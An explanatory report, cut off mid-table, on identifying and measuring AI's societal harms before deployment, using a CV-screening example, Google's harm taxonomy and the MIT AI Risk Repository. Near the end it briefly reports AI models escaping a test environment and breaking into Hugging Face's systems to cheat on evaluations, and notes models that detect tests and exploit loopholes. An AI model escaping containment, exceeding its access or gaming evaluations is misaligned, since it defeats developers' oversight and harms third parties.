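# Identifying and Measuring the Negative Societal Impacts of AI Systems Before Deployment

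## What counts as a negative societal impact, and what it means to measure one

A negative societal impact of an AI system is harm that extends beyond the individual user to groups, institutions or society, including small individual harms that add up. Developers, the organisations that buy their systems and regulators can all look for such impacts before a system goes into use. Identifying an impact means working out who could be harmed, how, and by which part of the system. Measuring it means assigning a number or rank to how likely the harm is, how severe it would be and how many people it would affect. The methods come partly from safety engineering and partly from the social sciences, which have long measured things that can't be observed directly, such as social class and political ideology.

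Suppose an employer gives a CV-screening assistant a job posting and a thousand applications. One model compares each CV with the posting and ranks the applicants. A language model then writes a short summary of each of the top fifty, and a recruiter reads the summaries and picks ten people to interview. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed several corporations that use language models to hire, then built the tests of hiring systems in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* around the same two steps, ranking and summarising.

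### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is damage that a person, group, institution or environment suffers. A qualified nurse suffers harm if the assistant ranks her too low because of her name and she misses the interview and the job. A hazard is a property or behaviour of the system that could lead to harm in some circumstances. In this example, the hazard is that the ranking shifts when the name on the CV changes, and it exists before the system is deployed. Risk is a possible harm, judged by how likely and how severe it is. The same unstable ranking carries a large risk if the employer discards nineteen in twenty applications unread, and a small one if a recruiter reads every CV anyway.

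Official definitions are similar to these but not identical. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the vocabulary of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The OECD calls actual harm an "AI incident", which it defines as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. This makes a hazard broader than a flaw in a system. It includes the unstable ranking, the time a recruiter caught the mistake just before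 it did harm, and the risk that nobody will catch it next month.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines AI harm more narrowly than the OECD, whose definition includes harms that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly". Hoffmann and Frase wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, after a year of annotating about 100 reported cases. Their framework requires an entity that suffers, a harm that happened or reasonably could happen, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. A link is direct if the harm would not have occurred without that behaviour. A driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 does not qualify, because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018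 does, because the car's model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians. If the recruiter would have turned the nurse down whatever her rank, her rejection is not an AI harm under CSET's framework.

CSET also distinguishes between tangible and intangible harm. Tangible harm is harm that a third party can observe and verify, such as a broken arm or lost income. Intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly, includes psychological harm, loss of privacy and differential treatment. One event can cause both. The Dutch tax authority, using a fraud-prediction system, wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits. The resulting debts were tangible harm, while the more frequent flagging of immigrant families was intangible. The OECD does not make this distinction. It classifies psychological harm under health, hate speech under violations of rights, and damage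 to a company's reputation under property.

The split between tangible and intangible harm is practical, because CSET's annotators agreed most readily about deaths and much less about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and so failed to broadcast the match. It is unclear whether this harmed the fans or the referee, or was just an annoyance. Counting only tangible harm gives cleaner data, but it would leave out most of what people fear from a hiring tool, since the nurse has suffered unequal treatment even if she finds a better job the next morning. Any estimate of risk also needs severity and spread, which Hoffmann and Frase left to later work.

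### What makes an impact societal

One nurse's lost job is an individual harm. It becomes a societal impact when the same ranking repeatedly places people lower who share a trait with her, such as a surname common in one ethnic group or a degree from abroad. A societal impact can also harm an institution as a whole rather than any single applicant. For example, a hospital that hires through the assistant may end up with a staff that its patients do not trust.

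Small harms also add up. Suppose the assistant causes applicants over fifty to lose one interview for every 200 applications they send. None of them would notice, and few employers would see it in their own figures. Across two million applications, they would lose 10,000 interviews. Perset and Aranda included the words "series of events" so that an accumulation of smaller incidents could count as a serious one.

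Some effects exist only at scale. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "algorithmic monocultures", a growing sameness in knowledge and creative work. The same can happen in hiring. An applicant who runs into one employer's odd tastes can apply elsewhere, but if forty employers in a city license the same AI assistant, she meets the same odd taste at all of them. Testing one copy of the software at one employer would not reveal this, however careful the testers were.

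### Three levels at which to look

Weidinger and her colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, proposed evaluating AI systems at three levels. They took the idea from safety engineering, a field that moved from checking components one by one to studying how a whole system behaves with people in it. At the level of capability, evaluators test the system and its parts. At the level of human interaction, they study what happens to people who use it or see its output. At the level of systemic impact, they look at the society, economy or natural environment around it. For the CV assistant, the levels come out like this:

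| Level | Question | What evaluators can do before launch | What usually has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the output change when only the name changes? | Run the assistant on old or invented CVs | Behaviour on applicants unlike the test cases |
| Human interaction | Do recruiters reject people because of a summary? | Experiments and trial sessions with recruiters | Habits that form over months of use |
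| Systemic impact | Who gets work across a city or a profession? | Pilots, forecasts, comparison with older screening software | Actual hiring patterns |

Capability is the level that developers can observe most fully before deployment. Seshadri and colleagues tested four ranking models by taking the five best-placed CVs for a job, changing the names to suggest another race or gender, and checking whether each CV stayed in the top five. On average, nearly half dropped out. The rankings sometimes moved about as much when the team swapped names within the same group, added a few typing errors or removed line breaks, so part of the problem was general brittleness rather than discrimination. The result describes a hazard in either case, but how many people miss out on jobs depends on what the recruiter does next and how many employers use the model.

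Weidinger and colleagues concede that a system's direct effects at the systemic level may stay unknown until after deployment, and that forecasts and comparable technologies offer only initial insight. But they do not treat the levels as a sequence, and think some work at each can start at any time. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that, of the existing generative AI evaluations the team reviewed, 85.6% tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The review covered only evaluations the team knew of in October 2023, so the imbalance matters more than the exact shares. The division of labour may be one cause. The researchers think governments and other outsiders are often best placed to study systemic impact, and outsiders may need new arrangements before they can test a system that its owner has not released.

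### From a vague concept to a number

Stereotyping, fairness and dignity have no natural unit. Social scientists call such things "constructs". Researchers can't observe them directly, so they infer them from something they can observe, and the inference rests on assumptions. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms discussed in the literature on algorithmic fairness come directly from a mismatch between the construct and what is measured in its place. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but arrests depend on the police as well as on the defendant. A bad measure can cause harm without any prejudice, as it did in Britain's Universal Credit benefits system, which measured monthly income over a rolling month. According to Human Rights Watch, a claimant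 who received one £1,000 salary on 30 March and the next on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in a month, and lose benefit.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted a procedure from political science for avoiding such mismatches in AI evaluation. Evaluators start with the background concept, which is everything people understand by a word, and narrow it to an explicit definition tied to things they can observe. Then they build an instrument, such as guidelines for human annotators or a classifier, and apply it to a sample to get numbers. They check whether the numbers are valid before using them. Wallach and colleagues object that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two popular tests of stereotyping in language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, left crowdworkers to decide whether a true generalisation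 about a group counts as a stereotype. Weidinger and colleagues cite a stereotype test that listed "Norwegian" and "salmon" as a harmful word pair.

Here is the procedure for stereotyping in the assistant's candidate summaries, with invented figures.

The background concept includes insults, guesses about family plans, faint praise and much else. The team narrows it to one pattern, in which summaries credit a woman's record to her temperament and a man's identical record to his competence. It defines a summary as "temperament-led" if phrases such as "supportive" and "pleasant" outnumber phrases such as "led" and "designed". Choosing this pattern leaves out race, age and disability. Job applicants or a trade union could most usefully object at this stage, because arguing about a definition takes no programming. Wallach and colleagues give that as a main reason for keeping the definition separate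 from the instrument.

As its instrument, the team has the assistant summarise each of 500 CVs twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's. Annotators who cannot see the names mark whether each summary is temperament-led. They flag 13% of the summaries for women's names and 7% of those for men's, so the measurement is a gap of six percentage points.

Whether the gap means anything depends first on how well the annotators agree. Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which different people put the same item in the same category. Suppose two annotators mark the same 100 summaries, each flags 10, and their verdicts match on 90. If each had flagged 10 at random, they would still have matched on about 82, mainly because both would leave most summaries unflagged (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement achieved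 beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance: (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Of the 15 summaries flagged by at least one annotator, only 5 were flagged by both, so the guidelines need revising.

The assistant's own output varies too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which follows Jacobs and Wallach, describes reliability as the stability of scores on retesting. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) checked for this by having each model summarise every combination of name, CV and job posting twice, to see how much the wording changed when the input stayed the same. Changing the name altered the wording slightly more than repeating the same input did.

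Two annotators can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it claims to measure, and Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for it. Some of this evidence is easy to gather by asking people. A colleague can judge whether the definition looks reasonable, and people from the groups concerned can point out what it misses. Wallach and colleagues learned this way that their list of patterns in demeaning text left out calling disabled people "inspirational". The scores should also resemble those of a classifier built to find the same pattern and differ from a plain measure of negative tone. They should fit what researchers already know about stereotyping and help predict other outcomes, such as which candidates recruiters pass over. The last kind of evidence concerns the consequences of measuring.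 If developers train the assistant to avoid the listed words, the score will improve even if the assistant stereotypes people as much as before.

Two studies of job-candidate summaries show how much an audit's findings depend on the measure it uses. Seshadri and colleagues scored summaries on reading ease, reading time, positive or negative tone, subjectivity, and regard for the person described. They then had human-resources staff compare summaries to check that these scores tracked differences that matter to people who hire. Names suggesting a different race produced statistically significant differences in up to 20% of tests, compared with 3% for gender. (These are shares of tests, not of candidates who got a worse summary.) Nghiem and colleagues collected nearly a million summaries from four fairly small models, none of them recent. Average tone differed between race and gender groups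 by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the factual content hardly changed. The differences they found were in the evaluative wording, mostly in unusually warm or cool assessments, so an auditor who measured only average tone would have passed all four models.

### Likelihood, severity and exposure

A risk estimate combines how often a harm happens with how bad it is. Suppose the assistant handles 50,000 applicants a year. It garbles a job title in 4% of cases, which takes the applicant a day to correct, and it wrongly discards 0.1% of applicants, who each lose 60 days' pay before finding other work. Over the year, applicants lose 50,000 × 0.04 × 1 = 2,000 days to garbled titles and 50,000 × 0.001 × 60 = 3,000 days to wrongful discards. The wrongful discards are therefore the larger risk, even though they happen one-fortieth as often.

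Assessors can seldom measure severity in days of pay, and more often score both likelihood and severity from 1 to 5. If they give the garbled titles 4 for likelihood and 1 for severity, and the wrongful discards 1 for likelihood and 4 for severity, both faults get a product of 4. This treats a wrongful discard as four times as severe as a garbled title, when it was actually 60 times as severe. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, note that severity scores in collections of AI incidents are often noisy or missing, that annotators disagree about them, and that many collections offer only ordered labels such as minor, moderate and severe. Such labels can rank harms but don't show how much worse one is than another, so a product of two such scores deserves little trust.

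The 0.1% is also an average, and it amounts to 50 people a year. If 40 of them come from the 2,500 applicants who trained abroad, the rate is 1.6% for that group and about 0.02% for everyone else. The overall rate would be the same if the errors were spread evenly. Averaging across products can hide differences in the same way. Seshadri and colleagues found that white women were the leading group among the top tenth of CVs 48% of the time with one company's ranking model and 5% of the time with another's. The mean is about 27%, close to the 25% expected by chance with four groups, although both models were badly skewed.

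Breaking results down by group is the usual remedy, but it misses some problems. Nghiem and colleagues describe "symmetric instability", in which the same CV gets a different assessment depending on the name, but no group consistently loses. When they passed the CV summaries to a language model acting as the hiring judge, the variation carried over into its decisions. A fairness audit that compares groups could find nothing wrong even though individual applicants are treated almost arbitrarily.

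Public databases now collect thousands of reported AI incidents, but a raw count of reports is a misleading measure of the harm a system does once it is in use. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use the system in ways that could lead to harm (called exposure), and how often each use does harm. As an example, the paper estimates that American users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbots encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Total harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7, while the rate per conversation fell from 60% to 33%. Over the same period,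 matching entries in one incident database rose from 2 to 12.

The estimates rely heavily on OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT, which the researchers extrapolated to every other chatbot. They gave only a 59% probability to their conclusion that exposure rose while harm per use fell. Still, the same kind of calculation applies to hiring. If complaints about the CV assistant double in a year when its use grows tenfold, it has probably become safer per applicant but more harmful in total, unless applicants have given up complaining. A developer needs the rate of harm to judge whether its latest fix worked, while a regulator needs both the rate and the total to decide where to send inspectors.

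### The timing problem

Much of the evidence that would settle these questions arrives after launch, when acting on it is hardest. David Collingridge described this problem in the early 1980s, and the Collingridge dilemma, as it is now called, is that a technology is easiest to change early on, when its effects are hard to foresee. Before launch, the maker of the CV assistant can replace the ranking model in a week, but it has no real applicants to learn from. Three years later, it has millions, but the model is harder to replace because several hundred employers have cut their recruiting staff and rely on the assistant to read CVs.

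Weidinger and colleagues think software eases the dilemma somewhat, because developers can update a product after release, at some cost. Developers can update the ranking model, but the employers' staffing is harder to change, and an update does not help applicants whom the assistant has already screened out.

Policymakers face the same problem with the most capable general-purpose systems. Rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". It adds that reliable testing before deployment has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Weidinger and colleagues recommend evaluating a system repeatedly, from the first plans and training data onwards, and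 continuing to monitor its effects after release.

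## Google's taxonomy of harms, built from 172 publications

A team can only test for harms it has thought of. A taxonomy, a set of defined categories for sorting harms, gives the team a list to start from. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) built one in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* by reviewing what researchers, mostly in computing, had written about harm and sorting it into five categories. Eight of the eleven authors worked at Google, and the others were at McGill University and the Australian National University.

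The team thought earlier taxonomies were useful but limited. Some covered a single setting, such as cyberbullying, or a single kind of model, such as image captioning. A search engine runs several kinds of model at once, so a taxonomy made for one of them leaves gaps. Others catalogued how systems fail, which helps engineers find faults but is less useful for working out who gets hurt. Researchers also used different words for similar harms, which made it harder for people in different jobs to discuss them.

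Shelby and colleagues define harm as the "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's deployment and operation. Their definition is broader than CSET's because it includes indirect harm, for example through a court ruling or a policy.

### Finding the publications

The team did a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject and covers a wider range of topics and study designs than a systematic review. A scoping review can show which harms researchers have written about, but not how often those harms happen.

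In February 2022, the team began searching a database run by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) for eight phrases. Five combined "harm" with a broad label (algorithmic, sociotechnical, data, AI, or ML for machine learning), one targeted existing taxonomies of harm, and the last two were "allocative harm" and "representational harm". This produced 118 papers, or 85 without duplicates. The researchers added 125 items by following citations, searching the output of campaign groups and professional bodies, and drawing on their own contacts and knowledge. A publication qualified if it discussed both an algorithmic technology and a harm or adverse impact from it. The team dropped 38 that failed this test or had no full text available, leaving 172.

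About 60% of the candidates therefore came from outside the database search, by routes that another team would find hard to repeat exactly. Two of the eight search phrases named representational and allocative harms, terms the team included because they had dominated the machine-learning literature since 2017. Shelby and colleagues later observe that research on these harms shows more depth and consensus than research on other harms. That may well be true, but a search for those two terms was bound to favour them. A search for "cultural harm" and "environmental harm" would have produced a different balance.

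According to a 2022 draft of the paper, the collection was 46% conference papers, 32% journal articles, and 22% preprints, reports and similar material. About nine in ten of the conference papers came from ACM venues.

### From 172 publications to five categories

Two researchers independently read every text in full and noted how it defined or described harm. They gave each new kind of harm a label, called a code, and put familiar kinds under existing codes. The team stopped looking for publications at "saturation", the point at which further reading yields no new themes. Saturation only applies to the kind of source a team is reading. Talking to a nurses' union, for example, might still reveal new harms after computing papers have stopped doing so.

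The researchers grouped the codes into categories using reflexive thematic analysis, a method developed by Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke. In this method, researchers accept that their own standpoints influence how they interpret a text, and they reflect on that influence. The team discussed its disagreements during the analysis. Another team could apply the same method correctly and arrive at different categories.

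The grouping took three passes:

1. The team sorted the definitions by theme and counted how often each appeared.
2. Going line by line, it merged codes that meant the same thing, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury".
3. It clustered the remaining harms by the setting in which they occur. Online stalking and the sharing of explicit images without consent, for example, went into a cluster called "hate, harassment, and violence".

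When a cluster contained several competing terms, the most frequently cited one became its name, provided it could cover the others. Three of the final categories (representational, allocative and quality-of-service harm) came from earlier research, where the terms were already well established. The other two, interpersonal and social system harm, emerged from the clustering.

Shelby and colleagues wanted a comprehensive but manageable list, mainly for practitioners who knew little about harms. A busy product manager would probably read five categories more readily than forty. But with only five, some harms fall under categories where a newcomer would not look for them.

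### The five categories

**Representational harm** occurs when a system portrays or classifies people in ways that reinforce a social group's subordination, even if no one loses a job or a loan as a result. Stereotyping is the most familiar form. Another is denying people the opportunity to identify themselves, as when a classifier assigns a non-binary person the wrong gender.

**Allocative harm** occurs when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from historically marginalised groups in areas that affect their material well-being, such as housing, work and healthcare. For example, advertisers who target housing adverts by race leave some people with fewer homes to choose from. Shelby and colleagues divide this category into loss of opportunity and economic loss. A 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach contrasted allocative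 harm with representational harm and helped to popularise both terms.

**Quality-of-service harm** occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. Shelby and colleagues cite research in which speech recognition systems made 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. People may respond by changing how they talk, which the team counts as a harm in itself, called increased labour. The category also includes the alienation people feel when a product seems not to have been made for them, and the loss of the benefits it was supposed to bring.

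**Interpersonal harm** occurs when technology damages relations between people or communities, or a person's sense of self and control over their own life. Its sub-types include violence carried out through technology, loss of agency, diminished health and well-being, and privacy violations. In one example, a woman who had recently left a controlling partner found that her car's air conditioning kept switching off while she was driving. She learned from customer support that a second person was connected to the car through its app. In another, a loan app disclosed a borrower's unpaid debt to friends and family, and the borrower lost friends and eventually a job.

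**Social system harm** covers large-scale effects on knowledge, culture, politics, the economy and the environment. Examples include bots that create a false impression of public agreement, trading systems that cause a "flash crash", and the energy and water that computing consumes. Shelby and colleagues note that people often feel such harms only indirectly, and that they need not come from a single incident. This category is the closest to the harms that the previous section described as existing only at scale.

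The frequency rule and the small number of categories lead to some odd classifications. The 2022 draft lists collisions among the causes of diminished health and well-being, which is a type of interpersonal harm. The death of the pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona would therefore belong in the same category as stalking and online abuse, where an engineer working on braking systems might not think to look.

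### Sorting the CV assistant's harms

The CV-screening assistant could cause harm in all five categories. The right-hand column below is an illustration.

| Category | Main sub-types | Possible harm from the CV assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping; demeaning, erasing or alienating groups; denying self-identification; treating social categories as natural | Summaries praise women for temperament and men for competence; the software guesses gender from first names |
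| Allocative | Loss of opportunity; economic loss | A nurse who trained abroad misses an interview and the pay that would have followed |
| Quality-of-service | Alienation; increased labour; loss of service or benefit | The assistant misreads foreign diplomas, so applicants spend evenings rewriting their CVs to suit it |
| Interpersonal | Loss of agency; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violations | Applicants cannot avoid the assistant or contest its ranking; it infers a pregnancy from a career gap |
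| Social system | Harms to information, culture, politics, the wider economy and the environment | Forty employers turn away the same people; recruiters lose the skill of reading CVs |

A team that had only swapped names on CVs would have found the problem in the first row and part of the second. It would probably have missed the evenings spent rewriting CVs and the lack of any way to contest a ranking. The team can leave blank the sub-types that don't fit. For instance, it is hard to see how a CV screener would enable stalking.

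The categories also overlap. If the assistant fails to recognise a nursing diploma from Manila, it is working worse for one group, which is a quality-of-service harm. If the nurse misses an interview as a result, that is also an allocative harm. If every hospital in the region uses the same software, the fault may be a social system harm too. A manager who counted categories would record three problems, although fixing one fault would remove them all.

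The 2022 draft classifies hiring discrimination in two ways. A summary table lists it under economic loss, while the text's discussion of loss of opportunity includes systems that rank men's CVs above others. Both categories are allocative harms, so the inconsistency matters little at the top level of the taxonomy, but it would affect counts of harms by sub-type.

Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that harms don't always fit neatly into one category. They assigned about 80% of the publications to more than one type of harm, and they advise considering how one harm leads to another rather than treating each in isolation. That works for a group trying to think of what could go wrong, but less well for statistics. The team warns against using the taxonomy alone to quantify a system's overall harm, and the categories contain no estimate of likelihood or severity. The team also deliberately offers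 no rules for identifying, evaluating or controlling harms, because it expects organisations to add the taxonomy to a process they already have.

The paper suggests that people can use the list at different levels of detail. A policy manager at the assistant's maker might only need to write "check for allocative harm" in a company guideline. The engineer who builds the test needs a more specific instruction, such as "compare interview rates for nurses who trained here and nurses who trained abroad".

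### What the consultation tested

The 2022 draft also describes a consultation with practitioners, which is not one of the five stages listed in the published version. The practitioners included AI ethicists, product and program managers, software engineers, user-experience researchers and social scientists. They used the taxonomy to think about harms in real or imagined projects and looked for gaps in it.

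According to the draft, the exercise helped to show that the taxonomy applies to many kinds of machine learning, including systems that generate content, classify items or rank them. Participants had specific plans for the taxonomy, and these varied enough to persuade the team not to prescribe one way of using it. Ethicists and managers thought it could widen the range of harms in their ethical reviews. Software engineers and researchers saw it as a guide to what to measure, for example when building classifiers that detect unsafe content.

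This is fair evidence that practitioners found the taxonomy useful and could see where it would fit into their work, but weak evidence that the list is complete. Participants who look for gaps can report only the harms they think of, and a taxonomy is meant to include the harms they would miss.

The consultation also did not measure inter-rater agreement, which would have required several people to sort the same cases separately. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) came closer to this, with a taxonomy that drew on more than 1,500 recorded incidents and issues and went through repeated tests with a purpose-built annotation tool. The consultation did not compare teams with and without the taxonomy either, so it is unclear how many more harms the taxonomy helps people find.

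### Whose harms reach the literature

A taxonomy built from publications reflects the interests of the people who publish. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their sources were mainly in English and favour Western perspectives, and that this affects which experiences people recognise as harm. They also say that their focus on scholarly work left out much of what community campaigners say about algorithmic systems. They prioritised harms described by marginalised communities where they could, and they call for research with those communities, but neither step fills the gap in the existing list.

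*Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* (Berman, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how the gap could mislead a well-meaning team. Developers of multilingual models often assume that everyone should be able to use language technology in their first language. If a model performs poorly in an Indigenous language, that looks like a quality-of-service harm, and one remedy is to collect more text and speech in the language. But some Australian Aboriginal and Māori communities care more about controlling their cultural knowledge, including language data, and passing it on to their children than about wider access to the technology. Collecting more data could harm these communities more than the model's poor performance does.

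Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy does cover the second concern, since it includes loss of cultural property and the collection of data without informed consent. A careful user could list both harms, but the taxonomy doesn't establish which should take priority. Berman and colleagues think developers are badly placed to decide. They call for communities to lead on such questions, and think taxonomies can help identify whom to involve.

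The taxonomy is also limited by its date. The team finished coding the publications in July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and the literature on chatbots and AI agents has grown enormously since. The taxonomy lists emotional manipulation under diminished health and well-being, which would remind a team building a companion chatbot to consider it but offer little detail. Shelby and colleagues say that new kinds of system are the hardest to anticipate, because there may be no users, no prototype and little research to consult. They expected others to extend the list.

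### How a taxonomy directs attention

Berman and colleagues also object to taxonomies of societal impact in general, including the one by Shelby and colleagues. One of the four authors, Ben Hutchinson, works at Google Research, so the disagreement is partly within Google. They argue that a taxonomy influences in several ways what evaluators look at.

Researchers usually write taxonomies of harm for a technology, such as language models or speech generators. This makes the technology look like the main cause of harm and its developers look like the people mainly responsible for addressing it. Berman and colleagues ask readers to imagine taxonomies for social settings instead. An employer that started with a list of harms from hiring, rather than from AI, might find that recruiting through friends of current staff excludes more people than its model for ranking applicants does.

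General-purpose systems also bias evaluators towards harms they can detect by testing the model on its own, because people use a product like ChatGPT in more settings than its developer can study. Google DeepMind reported an imbalance towards capability tests, which is consistent with this bias but doesn't show that taxonomies caused the imbalance. The problem is less serious for the CV assistant, because its maker knows where people will use it and can interview recruiters and applicants before launch.

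The third part of the argument is that putting harms side by side in a table encourages developers to trade one off against another, as if "community erasure" and "intellectual property" could be measured on the same scale. Once a method becomes standard, its assumptions are hard to change. Berman and colleagues point to environmental assessment, where cost-benefit analysis dominates and evaluators therefore express the worth of the environment in money.

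Berman and colleagues conclude that governance should come first, with affected communities or governments overseeing and monitoring AI systems in use and taxonomies serving as one input to that oversight. They leave out the practical details, which is a real weakness for a team with a launch next month. A community panel would also need a list of possible harms to start from, and might well use Google's taxonomy. But the panel could add to the list and decide which harms matter most, and Berman and colleagues do not want to leave those decisions to developers.

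In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) make a similar case about AI risk taxonomies in general. They argue that taxonomies are not neutral, because institutions with their own incentives build them for a purpose, and that the choice of categories influences where people look for solutions. For example, a taxonomy centred on systems tends to lead to technical safeguards, while one organised by cause may help people find places to intervene along the AI supply chain.

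One of their two recent examples is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get data for cheating on evaluations. Media reports described a "rogue" agent and an "out-of-control AI". An independent investigation identified human design decisions that contributed to the breach, but treated governance as outside its scope. Domino and Weedon think that treating risk as something inside the model leaves the leading AI companies and their technical experts to manage it, and sidelines questions of rights and accountability.

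This criticism applies only partly to Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. Their categories describe what happens to people rather than what a model can do, and they include the exploitation of workers and the environmental damage from computing, both of which reflect poorly on large technology companies. They also insist that technical fixes alone cannot remedy these harms. Still, most of them worked for a company that builds AI systems, and they designed the taxonomy for practitioners who also build them.

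The researchers had anticipated much of this. The published paper warns that taxonomies can draw action to some issues over others. The 2022 draft calls the result a paradox, because a list makes a team less dependent on what its members happen to think of but can also stop them from thinking further. As a simple precaution, a team could write down its own ideas before opening the taxonomy.

### Use since publication

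The clearest use of the taxonomy so far is in research. A group studying disability reviewed 76 publications and sorted 175 instances of algorithmic harm to disabled people into the five categories, which they divided into 48 narrower themes. The categories were broad enough to include harms from a field that Shelby and colleagues had not specifically set out to cover, but most of the useful detail came from the new review. Because the researchers adopted the five categories from the start, their work does not test whether a different set would have fitted better.

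There is less evidence that industry has used the taxonomy. The categories of representational, allocative and quality-of-service harm had already influenced industry standards, including Microsoft's, before Shelby and colleagues put them into a larger scheme. The 2022 draft reports how practitioners said they could use the full taxonomy, but describes no case in which anyone changed, delayed or cancelled a product because of it.

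## The MIT AI Risk Repository, and how its risks compare with recorded harms

Google's taxonomy is one of dozens, and the same word often means different things in different taxonomies. "Privacy" may refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data in one list and to government surveillance in another. A team that uses only one list also misses any risks that list omits. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) combines 74 of these taxonomies, including Google's, into a database of 1,725 risks, classified both by cause and by kind of harm. Most of the repository's team works at MIT's FutureTech research group or the University of Queensland.

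The team defines a risk as the possibility of "an unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI, with no reference to likelihood or severity. An entry can therefore describe a harm (such as a lost job), a hazard (such as a model that is easy to fool), or a background condition (such as weak regulation).

### Collecting the frameworks

In April 2024, the team searched an academic database and seven preprint servers for documents that mentioned AI, either risk or harm, and a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy". This search, together with citation searches and expert suggestions, produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learns from their decisions and shows the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped after 7,945 records, when they were no longer finding relevant ones.

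The shortcut saved months of work but could have missed relevant documents. One of four papers that the reviewers knew they should find was still several thousand places down the queue, and they found it only after switching to a second model. Of the 43 documents that qualified, 21 came from the database search and the rest from citations and experts. The team has since added 31 more from recommendations. The latest batch added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

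The team included only frameworks written in English and excluded any that dealt with a single industry or type of risk. Even a good list of harms from hiring software would therefore not be in the repository, and the maker of the CV assistant would have to find one separately.

Five researchers then copied every category and subcategory of risk, keeping the original wording where they could. If a framework has a heading "privacy risks" and lists "leaking sensitive information" under it, that makes two entries. A second framework with the same heading adds a third entry. The total of 1,725 is therefore the number of items in earlier lists, and the number of distinct risks is much smaller.

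### Starting from DeepMind's list

Shelby and her colleagues let their categories emerge from the publications they read. Slattery's team used a quicker method called best-fit framework synthesis, which starts from an existing taxonomy and repairs it:

1. Choose the published taxonomy that suits the purpose best.
2. Sort a sample of entries into its categories.
3. Look for common themes among the entries that do not fit.
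4. Add, rename or split categories to make room for them, then repeat with more entries.

To classify harms, the team started with a taxonomy of language model risks that Weidinger and other DeepMind researchers published in 2022. It had six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards, such as privacy leaks; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. It listed about twenty risks, and the researchers marked half as already observed and half as anticipated. The taxonomy was among the most cited and most comprehensive of the frameworks, but it covered only language models.

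That limitation showed in the first round, when Alexander Saeri tried to sort 100 entries. The entries that most often did not fit were about systems that fail or that attackers can break into. A self-driving car that does not recognise a pedestrian, for instance, involves neither misinformation nor a malicious user. The team put attacks on AI systems together with privacy and created a seventh category, "AI system capability & safety", for the rest. It contained five risks: AI that pursues its own goals, lack of capability or robustness, lack of transparency, AI sentience and rights, and lethal autonomous weapons.

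After a second round with another 100 entries, the team renamed the category "AI system safety, failures & limitations" and removed autonomous weapons, which now appear under malicious use. In the third round, Saeri sorted the remaining 577 entries, and the team split the risk of AI pursuing its own goals in two. Some entries described how a system behaves, such as deceiving its users, while others described what it can do, such as persuading people or helping to build weapons. The team moved these abilities into a separate subdomain, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". The published version also includes multi-agent risks, which arise from interactions between AI systems.

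This revision shows that the method can correct a serious gap in its starting point. But the other six domains still follow DeepMind's list closely, and a team that had started from Google's five categories might have drawn different boundaries. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the first framework acts as a lens. The finished taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains:

| Domain | Subdomains |
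|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
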